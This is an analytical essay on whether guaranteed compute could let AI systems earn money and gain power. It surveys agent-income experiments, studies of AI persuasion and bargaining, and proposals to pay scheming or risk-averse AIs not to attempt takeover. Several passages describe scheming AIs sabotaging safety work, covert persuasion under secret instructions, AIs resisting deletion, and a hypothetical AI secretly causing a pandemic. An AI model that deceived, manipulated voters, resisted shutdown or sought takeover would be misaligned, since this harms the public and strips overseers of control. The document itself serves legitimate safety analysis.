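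*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, is a rare financial record of a failure. The author, who claims to be an AI agent, had $30 a day to run a language model. It earned the $50 from one client, who paid for a bot in the second week, and earned nothing after that. Two publishing platforms banned or suspended its accounts, apparently without explanation, and a third limited how often it could post. One job market for agents rejected all its bids, and another never led to any work.

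With guaranteed compute, the $50 would have been all profit, but that is only 63 cents a day. If the agent could have resold its daily $30 of compute at cost, it would have made 47 times as much. A shortage of compute also explained little of its difficulty. With more, it could have written more articles and submitted more bids, but the platforms had closed its accounts and it was being turned down for jobs.

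The agent wrote the ledger itself, and nobody has confirmed it. The $2,370 was a subsidy from a source the ledger doesn't identify, and the post includes a request for readers to extend it by buying a $5 collection of essays. Buying the essays to keep the agent running would be closer to a gift than a purchase. The accounts and the remaining money probably belonged to whoever set the agent up.

### Claude's shop

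In Project Vend, a real version of the simulated vending business, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. Anthropic employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

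In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company gave newer Claude models better tools for tracking stock and costs, added an AI manager, and opened shops in other cities. The business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and found the AI manager less useful.

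The shop's income came from real sales, which makes it better evidence of paid work than anything in the x402 data. But in the first phase, its customers were mostly employees of the company that made the model, and many enjoyed testing it. Some of the sales also came from publicity, because a shop run by an AI is a novelty.

As far as the published accounts show, the shop didn't have to pay for Claude's compute, so it effectively had a compute guarantee. It still couldn't cover its other costs in the first month. A better model with better tools and rules later improved the results. The companies running the experiment owned the money, and Claude had no legal claim to any profit.

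### Truth Terminal's fortune

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with no business, became much richer. The researcher Andy Ayrey created it in 2024 as an account on the social network X, using a language model he had trained on odd internet humor. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin. In October an unknown person created a memecoin, Goatseus Maximus, based on one of the chatbot's running jokes, and people sent some of the coins to its wallet. The account promoted the coin, and within weeks the coin's total market value passed $1 billion. The wallet's share was worth millions of dollars on paper, but the coin later lost most of its value.

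The bitcoin and the coins were gifts, not wages, and the coins became valuable because other people speculated on them. The wallet's paper value overstates what it could have raised, because selling everything at once would probably have alarmed the people who had bought because of Truth Terminal.

The episode shows that an AI can attract money through attention, a source of income that prices per chip-hour don't measure. Running one chatbot takes little compute. A thousand more copies would have written a thousand times as many posts but wouldn't have attracted a thousand grants, because much of the appeal was that there was only one. A large compute guarantee would therefore have added little to this kind of income.

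Ayrey controlled the wallet and, at least early on, chose which of the model's posts to publish. He has talked about putting the assets into a legal entity that would hold them for the AI's benefit. Until that entity exists, they seem to belong to him. Even then, the entity would own them rather than the AI, and the people running it would have to decide what benefits the AI.

### Missing failures and unseen help

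Published stories of profitable agents are a poor guide to how often agents make money, because few people write about an agent that earned nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each spend $1,000 on an agent, and ten of the agents earn $5,000 each by luck while the rest earn nothing. Readers may see ten stories of a $4,000 profit, although the 1,000 owners together lost $950,000. Samiopenlife's ledger is useful partly because it records a failure, which people seldom publish, but a single failure is no better evidence about the average than a single success.

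Human help is also hard to see from outside. Someone may have picked the market, opened the accounts, passed an identity check or restarted the agent when it got stuck. If a person spends ten hours a month on such jobs and that time is worth $50 an hour, an agent that clears $300 a month loses $200 once the labor is counted. An owner can also run many versions and describe only the best one, or delete the worst posts before anyone reads them. To show that an agent had supported itself, a report would need to list every agent that was started, all the money and labor that people put in, and every cost, including those of failed attempts.

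Another problem is that publishing an agent's results can change them. People who read that an agent will stop when its money runs out may buy something from it out of curiosity or pity. This income is real, but an agent would get much less of it if many others already had the same story.

### Who owns an agent's money

In the typical x402 arrangement, a developer puts USDC into a wallet and lets the agent spend it, much as an employer might give an employee a company card. A tool Coinbase launched in May 2026 lets agents trade from the user's own account, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). The law firm Fenwick also assumes that the money is the user's. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, it treats the question of how a seller can verify that a user authorized an agent's payment as an open problem.

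An Automaton that creates a key no person has copied may be the only party able to spend the money, even though the person who launched it is presumably the legal owner. Outsiders may not be able to tell who launched it. People can claim an agent's address in public registers, but Hodge notes that most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do.

Developers can also program agents to share income with them. Qu and colleagues describe agents that keep all their income, agents that share a wallet with the developer, and agents that pay the developer part of any surplus above a set balance. They expect arrangements that pay developers to appear first, since developers decide what to build. Under those arrangements, a compute guarantee would raise the developer's income as well as the agent's. If an agent earns $3,000 a month, spends $2,500 of it on compute and splits the rest equally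 with its developer, the developer gets $250. If a guarantee covered the compute, the developer would get $1,500.

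## Experiments on persuasion and bargaining

An AI system that must hand over everything it earns could still gain influence by changing people's minds or by bargaining better than others. Researchers have run large experiments on both. The key question for a holder of guaranteed compute is whether more compute produces more influence. A persuader can use extra compute to run a larger model, think longer about each reply, or hold more conversations at once.

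### What one conversation does

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and the average model version moved opinion 9.4 points towards its assigned position. An average shift of this size can come from many people becoming slightly less sure of their views, so it doesn't show how many changed sides.

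A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and compared AI with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare for eight paid hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but slowing the AI to a debater's pace did. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. When limited to about 55 words every 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

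Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader who wanted lasting influence would therefore have to return to the same people, who might not want to talk again.

Conversations can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking with an AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A system might therefore mobilize sympathizers even if it converted few opponents, though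 signing a petition takes much less effort than most political work.

Newer models have also become more persuasive than campaign advertising. In early 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) then tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Conversations with four of them raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video.

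### Larger models and longer thinking

The 2025 *Levers* experiments measured the effects of model size, training, instructions and personal information separately. The last column of the table is an inference about running costs.

| Change | Added effect (points out of 100) | Extra compute per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | About three times as much |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 | At least 12 times as much writing |
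| Choosing the best of 12 or 20 replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 12 to 20 times as much writing |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Little |
| Using information about the listener | 0.4 | Little |

The threefold figure assumes that developers increase a model's size and its training data in the same proportion. Ten times the training compute then produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token when it runs. The larger model would move an average listener 11.0 points instead of 9.4, a gain of 17%. If the persuader kept the smaller model and used the same compute for more conversations, it could talk to 3.2 times as many people. More conversations would be a much better use of the compute, as long as there were more people to talk to.

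Even the 17% may be too high for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among these models. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior. By comparison, the fitted curve predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

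Single messages show diminishing returns too. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), 25,982 Americans read messages written by 24 models or by people. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points to a message's persuasive effect, so each further point required a much bigger increase than the last. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models tested, did not significantly outperform a model with only 7 billion weights. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic more often. The leading models already did both perfectly, so making them larger could bring no further gain in these respects.

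In the closest thing to a test of whether longer thinking makes a model more persuasive to people, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn of the conversation, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat an older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their replies were more alike, so the second model had little to choose from.

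Nobody appears to have tested whether longer private reasoning makes a model better at persuading people. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models trying to change one another's answers. On factual questions, private reasoning changed three models' average success rates by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 percentage points. In one test, showing the reasoning to the listening model raised success from 46.3% to 65.8%, but meaningless filler of the same length raised it to 62.3%. Extra compute might therefore help a system influence other AI agents just by making its messages longer, but these results are weak evidence about persuading people.

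Instructions need almost no compute, but their effect depends on the model. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best in the *Levers* experiments, but when Chen and colleagues gave it to GPT-4.1, the model's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Gains in persuasion also came with some loss of accuracy. In the most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, nearly 30% of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate. Participants heard from only one persuader, so no opponent could point out the errors.

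### From paid surveys to ordinary use

Most participants in these experiments agreed to discuss a political topic for pay, unlike people who open a chatbot to plan a trip. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this difference matters. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot over the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

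The single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). It moved support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the chatbot's side, while hidden persuasion moved support by 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few opportunities to mention the policy, although the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group whose chatbot had the secret instructions had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, which raised the proportion to 60%. The chatbot mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of its conversations, usually in a few sentences.

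More mentions might not have helped much either. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as users who gave it the fewest, but their views did not shift more. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so pushing harder would probably drive some of them away.

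The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so hidden persuasion took dozens of conversations per person. It had a tenth of the effect of one conversation with open persuasion. Extra compute would not have helped, because the chatbot already had enough to answer every message.

A campaign also has opponents, and if two equally persuasive systems argue opposite sides to the same voters, much of their effect may cancel out, however much compute each has. Few experiments test this, so a shift of 10 or 20 points is a better guide to what an unopposed persuader can do than to election results.

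### Compute for talking, money for attention

The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly

people reached × share who engage × average shift,

where the shift is the increase in the proportion who support the position. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues placed advertisements with Meta, the owner of Facebook, that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.88%) made at least two statements to it. In the survey experiment, conversations had raised support by about 5 percentage points a month later. If they did the same here, the campaign persuaded

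8,253 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 3.7 people.

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, or $3.65 for all 73. The advertisements and gift cards cost $264, about 72 times as much.

Suppose a system has 5,000 guaranteed chip-hours a month, worth $13,700 at the October 2026 price. It could hold 274,000 conversations at 5 cents each. Recruiting that many people in the same way would mean showing its advertisement to 31 million people and spending about $990,000 on advertising and gift cards. The system might then persuade 13,700 people, at about $73 each. Free compute would reduce that cost only to $72. If instead twice as many people responded to the same advertisement and the gift cards cost half as much per conversation, it would fall to about $37.

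A system with no other money would do better to rent out nearly all its chip-hours. It could keep 68 for conversations, rent out the other 4,932 for about $13,500, and spend that money on attracting people. This would allow about 3,700 conversations and persuade 187 people. If the system could neither rent out its compute nor sell its work, it would have enough compute to talk with the population of a small city but no money to attract people, so it would reach hardly anyone.

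These figures are rough. A holder that ran its own model might pay much less than 5 cents, which would make attention an even larger part of the total cost. People who answer an advertisement may be harder to persuade than people who regularly take surveys. The response rate could fall as a campaign grows, because the most willing people answer first.

A popular chatbot already has an audience. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have half a million on these subjects without paying to attract them. Whoever controlled the service could reach far more voters than a newcomer with the same number of chips. A compute guarantee doesn't provide that audience, although a system could try to attract one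 by offering free help with everyday tasks.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

Bargaining could turn compute into money more directly, because both sides have already chosen to talk. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and information from a short interview about what its employee wanted. It could post offers, haggle and close deals without asking for approval. In the version of the market whose deals the employees honored by exchanging the real goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

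Anthropic secretly varied the model in parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these were advantages of 13% and 12%. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

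The owners who did worse mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily explain. The participants worked for the company and were mostly trading cheap items, so they had little reason to look for a few lost dollars and probably checked less carefully than someone selling a house would.

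Opus costs more to run than Haiku, so its advantage of about $2.50 is worthwhile only when the extra tokens cost less than that. The advantage would easily cover the extra cost on large contracts, but perhaps not on a $3 bag of ping-pong balls. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its results.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether stronger models bargain better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got better prices as buyers and as sellers, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between model size and bargaining results across model families. Sellers in that test did better when they had a monopoly, an advantage that doesn't depend on skill.

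Some of the disagreement may arise because better models mainly learn to avoid giving too much away. Economists call the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept the *surplus*. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 kept 44 to 50% of the surplus as a buyer, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17 to 30%. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a stronger buyer did not necessarily get a better deal, and the more capable models tended towards balanced outcomes. The explanation would fit both results. If it is right, a strong agent would gain a lot against a weak one, but a system would gain little by improving a model that already got half the surplus.

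A guarantee could also improve a system's bargaining position without making it smarter. Suppose a job is worth $300 to a client, and the two sides agree on a price halfway between their limits. A system that is about to run out of money for chips might accept as little as $50, so the price would be $175. A system that could earn $100 by renting out its guaranteed compute instead would refuse less than that, so the price would be $200.

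Models may fail to use this advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), AI negotiators largely ignored differences in the two sides' alternatives to a deal, and they often conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak. Programmers could partly correct this by setting a price the agent can't go below.

Extra compute would also let a buyer negotiate with many sellers and take the best offer. If final prices are spread evenly between $80 and $120, a buyer who approaches one seller pays $100 on average. The average lowest price is $84 with nine sellers and $80.40 with 99. Approaching nine sellers instead of one therefore saves $16, while approaching another 90 saves only $3.60 more, so a very large compute guarantee would be little better than a small one for buying a single item. A large guarantee would help more with many separate purchases, but only if the system had the money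 to make them.

### Spending earnings on influence

A system could instead use money from rent or work to pay for political advertising. Chen and colleagues estimated that advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbots. This comparison depends heavily on how much weaker persuasion is outside a survey. They assumed that advertisements would keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest estimate among 12 experts they consulted, and that chatbots would keep all of theirs.

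The median expert expected 14% of an advertisement's effect to remain. At $50 per 1,000 views, advertising would then cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept 14% of their effect, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. Advertising might therefore be much cheaper than chatbots, and it is easier to expand because broadcasters and video sites already have the audience. A system that earned $13,700 a month and spent it all on advertisements would persuade 137 people on the first assumption, at $100 each, and about 1,900 on the second, at about $7 each.

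Larger bodies of evidence support low estimates. Velez and colleagues cite a set of 59 randomized experiments in which campaign advertisements had small effects regardless of message, sender or audience. Advertising can still decide a close election, particularly if one side spends far more than the other, but the opponent can respond with its own advertisements.

Hired people can visit homes and attend meetings, which chatbots can't do, but they are expensive. The professional canvassers in the 2026 comparison with AI earned £140 an hour and moved opinion by 6.9 points in text chats. A ten-minute conversation therefore costs £23 in wages, several hundred times the 5 cents that Chen and colleagues paid to run a chatbot. The canvassers usually talk to people face to face, so the test may understate what they can do. But a review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact persuaded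 very few voters in general elections.

Lobbying could achieve more with less money because it needs to reach only a few officials. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with members of the US Congress. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, they met senior officials three to four times as often. But access doesn't guarantee results. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because well-funded groups often opposed one another.

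Money probably matters more on narrow questions that attract little public attention and no organized opposition. American companies that lobbied for a temporary tax cut on foreign profits in 2004 saved roughly $220 for every dollar spent lobbying for it, according to a study of their disclosures, although the lobbying may not have caused all of the savings. An AI system with a modest income might have better odds of changing an obscure rule on who may rent cloud computing than of changing many votes. It would need a person or company willing to hire the lobbyists, and in the United States the lobbyists would have to disclose that client's name.

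## Estimates of how large a guarantee would have to be to shift power

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much compute an AI system would need before its income gave it serious power. The closest figures come from proposals to pay AI systems for cooperating with people. The payment has to be large enough to matter to the system but too small to make it much more powerful. The proposed amounts range from ten cents a day to most of the universe. They vary this much mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the system wants.

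### Ten cents a day

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers an AI system that has different goals from its developer and might try to take over the world. If cooperating earns it nothing, it has little to lose by trying. The paper proposes paying the system and letting it spend the money on almost anything, after some vetting. Developers would also train it to be *risk-averse*, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before, so it would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

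In the paper's main example, the system values a total wealth of *w* dollars at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−0.01 × *w*).

This value can never exceed 1, and $1,000 already brings it to 0.99995, so owning the universe is hardly better than owning $1,000. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability *q* and otherwise leave it with nothing, while people would pay it for cooperating with probability *p*. It prefers to cooperate if the payment is more than

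100 × ln(*p* / (*p* − *q*)) dollars,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *q* is 50% and *p* is 51%, the payment comes to about $394. That is a lump sum. To a system that discounts the future at 10% a year, it is worth the same as a permanent wage of roughly ten cents a day.

The price depends heavily on how much the system trusts people to pay. If it were 90% sure of being paid, $81 would be enough. If it thought payment no more likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough. The paper acknowledges that its scheme fails for a system that is nearly certain of winning, and proposes it for earlier, weaker systems. Even those may find a promise hard to check, because the developer controls almost everything they read. The paper's main remedy is to pay as promised and build a public record of doing so.

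*Risk-Averse AIs* gives several reasons why such a wage would probably not help a system take over. Ten cents buys very little, and developers would probably shut down a system that spent its money suspiciously. By then, AI systems may also be running companies and advising governments, so the wage would add little to their power. The paper compares them to generals whose dictator gives them expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine barely improves their chances in a coup, but it may make them less inclined to stage one.

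Risk aversion would also keep a system from growing rich through investment, according to the paper. A standard formula from portfolio theory supports this. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than safe bonds and vary by 20 points from year to year, the system in the example would put about $125 into shares, however rich it was. It could keep the rest in bonds, but its share of total wealth would shrink if other investors earned more.

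The argument is weakest in the paper's main example. When trust is 51% and the chance of takeover is 50%, a wage that raised the chance of takeover by one percentage point would make the deal impossible at any price. With trust at 90%, the same increase would raise the price only from $81 to $84.

### If the system is less cautious

The payment depends heavily on how risk-averse the system is. The table keeps the chance of takeover at 50% and the chance of payment at 51%.

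| How the system values wealth | Payment needed | Daily equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly risk-averse (the example above) | $394 | About 10 cents |
| 10,000 times less risk-averse | $3.94 million | About $1,000 |
| Risk-neutral | Over 98% of the universe | None that anyone could pay |

A risk-neutral system values every extra dollar equally. *Risk-Averse AIs* says that keeping such a system from rebelling would take more than half of the universe's resources. That figure assumes the system fully trusts the offer, and at 51% trust it rises to 98% (0.50 divided by 0.51). Paying that much would itself be a loss of power, which the payment is meant to prevent. The paper points out that a system with half the universe would soon be in a good position to seize the rest.

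Ordinary bets would barely distinguish the second system in the table from a risk-neutral one. It values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000, and a 50% chance of $100,000 at about $48,750, which a risk-neutral system would value at $50,000. The paper suggests training systems on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing them with prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to very high stakes. But the prizes were hypothetical, and nobody can safely offer a system a real chance to take over the world. The ten-cent figure is useful only if the training carries over to that case.

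Developers could also make a system too risk-averse. A system far more risk-averse than the one in the example would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating.

### Ten million copies

At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, ten cents a day rents an H100 for a little over two minutes. At Epoch's median rate from late 2025, that provides about 11 minutes of human-equivalent work. One system with that much labor poses little threat, but developers run many copies of a model. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every running copy, because a copy that cares only about its own income would not be satisfied by a payment to another.

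Ten million copies would cost $1 million a day. If the copies spent it all on compute, they could keep about 15,000 H100s running and do the work of about 230,000 full-time people. At $2 an hour per H100, a typical price in some earlier periods, they could do the work of about 310,000. The table shows the results for higher wages. Its last column is based on an illustrative world total of AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s.

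| Daily wage per copy | Total per day | H100s it would rent | Full-time workers matched | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1 million | 15,000 | 230,000 | 0.04% |
| $1 | $10 million | 150,000 | 2.3 million | 0.4% |
| $10 | $100 million | 1.5 million | 23 million | 4% |
| $1,000 | $10 billion | 150 million | 2.3 billion | 380% |

The third row matters most because the paper advises paying ten or a hundred times the minimum in case developers have misjudged the system. At a hundred times the minimum, the copies could rent more chips than the 1.1 million that Epoch attributed to OpenAI in late 2025. The claim that payments would add little to a system's power is convincing at the minimum wage, but not at a hundred times that wage with this many copies. The last row is impossible because it would need almost four times as many chips as the world is thought to have.

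The wage can also be compared with the compute the copies already use. Suppose a chip produces 1,500 tokens a second and serves 15 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Each copy then uses about $4.40 of chip time a day while working for its employer. A wage of ten cents a day would add about 2% to that, which fits the comparison with the generals' wine. Ten dollars a day would more than triple it, and the copy would control the added compute.

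The worker figures are less alarming than they sound. They cover only tasks that current models can do, and given Epoch's range, the 230,000 could be anywhere from 12,000 to 9.5 million. The copies' labor would also sell for only about $1 million a day, because anyone else could rent the same chips.

How much this income matters depends on whether the copies pool it. Ten million copies with separate aims would each have a few minutes of chip time. If they shared an aim, they would have a combined budget of $365 million a year. At $100 per persuaded voter, the higher of the two costs worked out earlier, spending it all on political advertising would persuade 3.65 million people a year. The cost per voter probably wouldn't stay the same at that scale, but few political donors have $365 million to spend every year.

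However, copies that care equally about one another's income would not all need to be paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that ten cents to one copy would then satisfy them all. Paying every copy is therefore most wasteful, and most likely to create a powerful group, when the copies are united. But if they were also as risk-averse as intended, they would have almost no use for the extra money. The danger is a united group that is not risk-averse, and ten cents a day would not buy that group's cooperation anyway.

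### Money set aside for later

A guarantee can also be smaller if it is offered before a system has much chance of taking control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A risk-neutral system that put its chances at 1%, and thought the offer 51% likely to be honored, would accept about 2% of future resources rather than requiring 98%. In return, it might reveal its real aims, report security holes or stop sabotaging safety research.

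The system would control very little of this money at first. A developer would donate it to a foundation, whose trustees would have a duty to further the system's interests without breaking the law or endangering humanity. If the developer could partly verify that the system had kept its side of the deal, the system could spend part of the money on harmless things. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay invested until society is stable and people have better tools for judging what the system did. The money might then pay for compute that the system could use to reflect on its values or run copies of itself.

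This delay prevents the system from using its payment to gain power during the period that Redwood worries about most. The eventual payment could still be large, because an invested fund can keep pace with the economy, whereas a fixed allotment of today's chips becomes a smaller share of total compute as more chips are built. In the meantime, the trustees would have influence, since they would choose the investments and might vote the shares.

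A set of research notes on an AI safety forum estimates the benefit of a much larger promise, in which a leading AI company commits 10% of its equity to payments for AI systems. The calculation starts with a 15% chance that the offer makes a given system cooperate when it otherwise would not. It halves this because other systems might have cooperated anyway, and assumes that cooperation would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 17 percentage points. It then multiplies by 20%, the chance that systems are secretly misaligned at all, and by 55% to account for what developers might learn without a deal. The estimated reduction in takeover risk is about 0.14 percentage points. The author advises against taking the number at face value and does not estimate the costs.

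Those costs include whatever power the equity would bring. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $100 billion. Spending 5% of it a year would provide $5 billion, enough to keep about 208,000 H100s running, or half a percent of the assumed world total. The notes treat this mainly as a long-term promise, so the systems would not have the chips while the company was still deciding whether to trust them. A compute guarantee that starts at once leaves less time for the system to prove itself, and for people to find out what it wants, before it has the compute.

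### Owners with something to lose

Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) comes closest to proposing a compute guarantee. She argues that advanced AI systems will resist people mainly because people can delete them. Her remedy is to make deletion a crime and give each system inalienable ownership of its weights and of the compute it needs to exist. She gives several reasons why a system would not then prepare a takeover: it might sincerely hold human values, rival systems would have an interest in stopping it, and a war would endanger the chip factories and power stations it depends on.

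The proposal does not specify how much compute a system needs to exist, or how to count systems that can copy themselves. A system that owned its weights would also not have to pay license fees. Making the compute inalienable might stop the system from leasing it out, but would not stop it from selling its work.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, favor giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages over promising to protect their wellbeing. They doubt such promises would last, because they benefit one side at the other's expense and people would be tempted to withdraw them later. The same objection seems to apply to guaranteed compute that a system does nothing to earn. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to continue it. In one of their examples, people give AI systems computing power in return for a cure for cancer.

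One worry is that property would let AI systems buy weapons, influence or more intelligence. One argument in response is that their choice to fight would depend on whether conflict would leave them better off than cooperation, not just on whether they could win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side had an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that.

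In the same example, if accumulated wealth raised AI systems' chance of winning to 90%, they could expect 72% from a war and humans 8%. Both sides would still do better with peace, but only on terms that left humans with between 8% and 28%. Wealth could therefore shift a lot of power to AI systems without making war rational for either side.

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights only on the condition that AI systems don't use their wealth to become more able to harm people. They also oppose rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy, partly because large numbers of coordinated copies could remove the incentive to cooperate. They concede that their scheme would do little good once AI systems had nothing to gain from trading with humans.

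In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own would have reason to leave human property alone, even if that trade ended and humans produced nothing. They would have the same reason that the other 49 states have not to seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of private and state wealth, though those states could amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi's main explanation is that after a seizure every other owner would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing.

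In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host, Daniel Filan, objects that AI systems could clearly distinguish owners who still do useful work from owners who don't, so seizing the second group's property need not frighten the first. Assadi replies that newer models may make every AI obsolete in turn, so each has a reason to protect owners who no longer work. This is a good answer if progress continues and older systems keep separate interests, but it is much weaker if a system can upgrade itself indefinitely or expects a successor with the same aims.

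Assadi recognizes that the argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need property law. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%. He would not give property to today's models, because he thinks owners need desires that persist across contexts. His job at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, may also be relevant.

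He expects property rights to reward companies for making AI systems that willingly hand over part of their wages to cover training costs. *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly expects an AI that shares human aims to spend its pay on things people value. If both are right, these systems will accumulate little, while those with different aims will keep their money. Total AI wealth might then look harmless while most of what AIs kept belonged to the systems people had most reason to worry about.

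### Losing influence without a war

Secure property rights protect what people own, but people's share of wealth can still shrink as the total grows, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that humans' share may become very small. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems kill or rob people, from a peaceful kind, in which humans keep their rights and grow richer while AI systems gain most of the wealth and make most of the decisions. He thinks sophisticated AI minds may have interests as worthy as ours, and that people who let their children grow up and gain power should not refuse an AI the same freedom just because it isn't biological.

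A reader of one of Barnett's essays asked where AI systems would get money, since competition would probably push their wages down to the cost of running them. Barnett thinks they might earn more than that at first, while labor is still scarce, and sees nothing wrong with subsistence wages. Guaranteed compute is one answer to the reader's question, so it is more important to Barnett's peaceful transition than he suggests.

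Other critics doubt that the transition would stay peaceful. An AI that is allowed to own property can still gain by breaking the remaining rules. One critic imagines a system that could double its wealth by secretly causing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Owning property gives it something to lose, but a risk-neutral system might still take the gamble. Barnett replies that AI systems would have less reason to harm people as people became less able to obstruct them. This may be true of deliberate attacks, but it is less reassuring about harm that AI systems cause through indifference.

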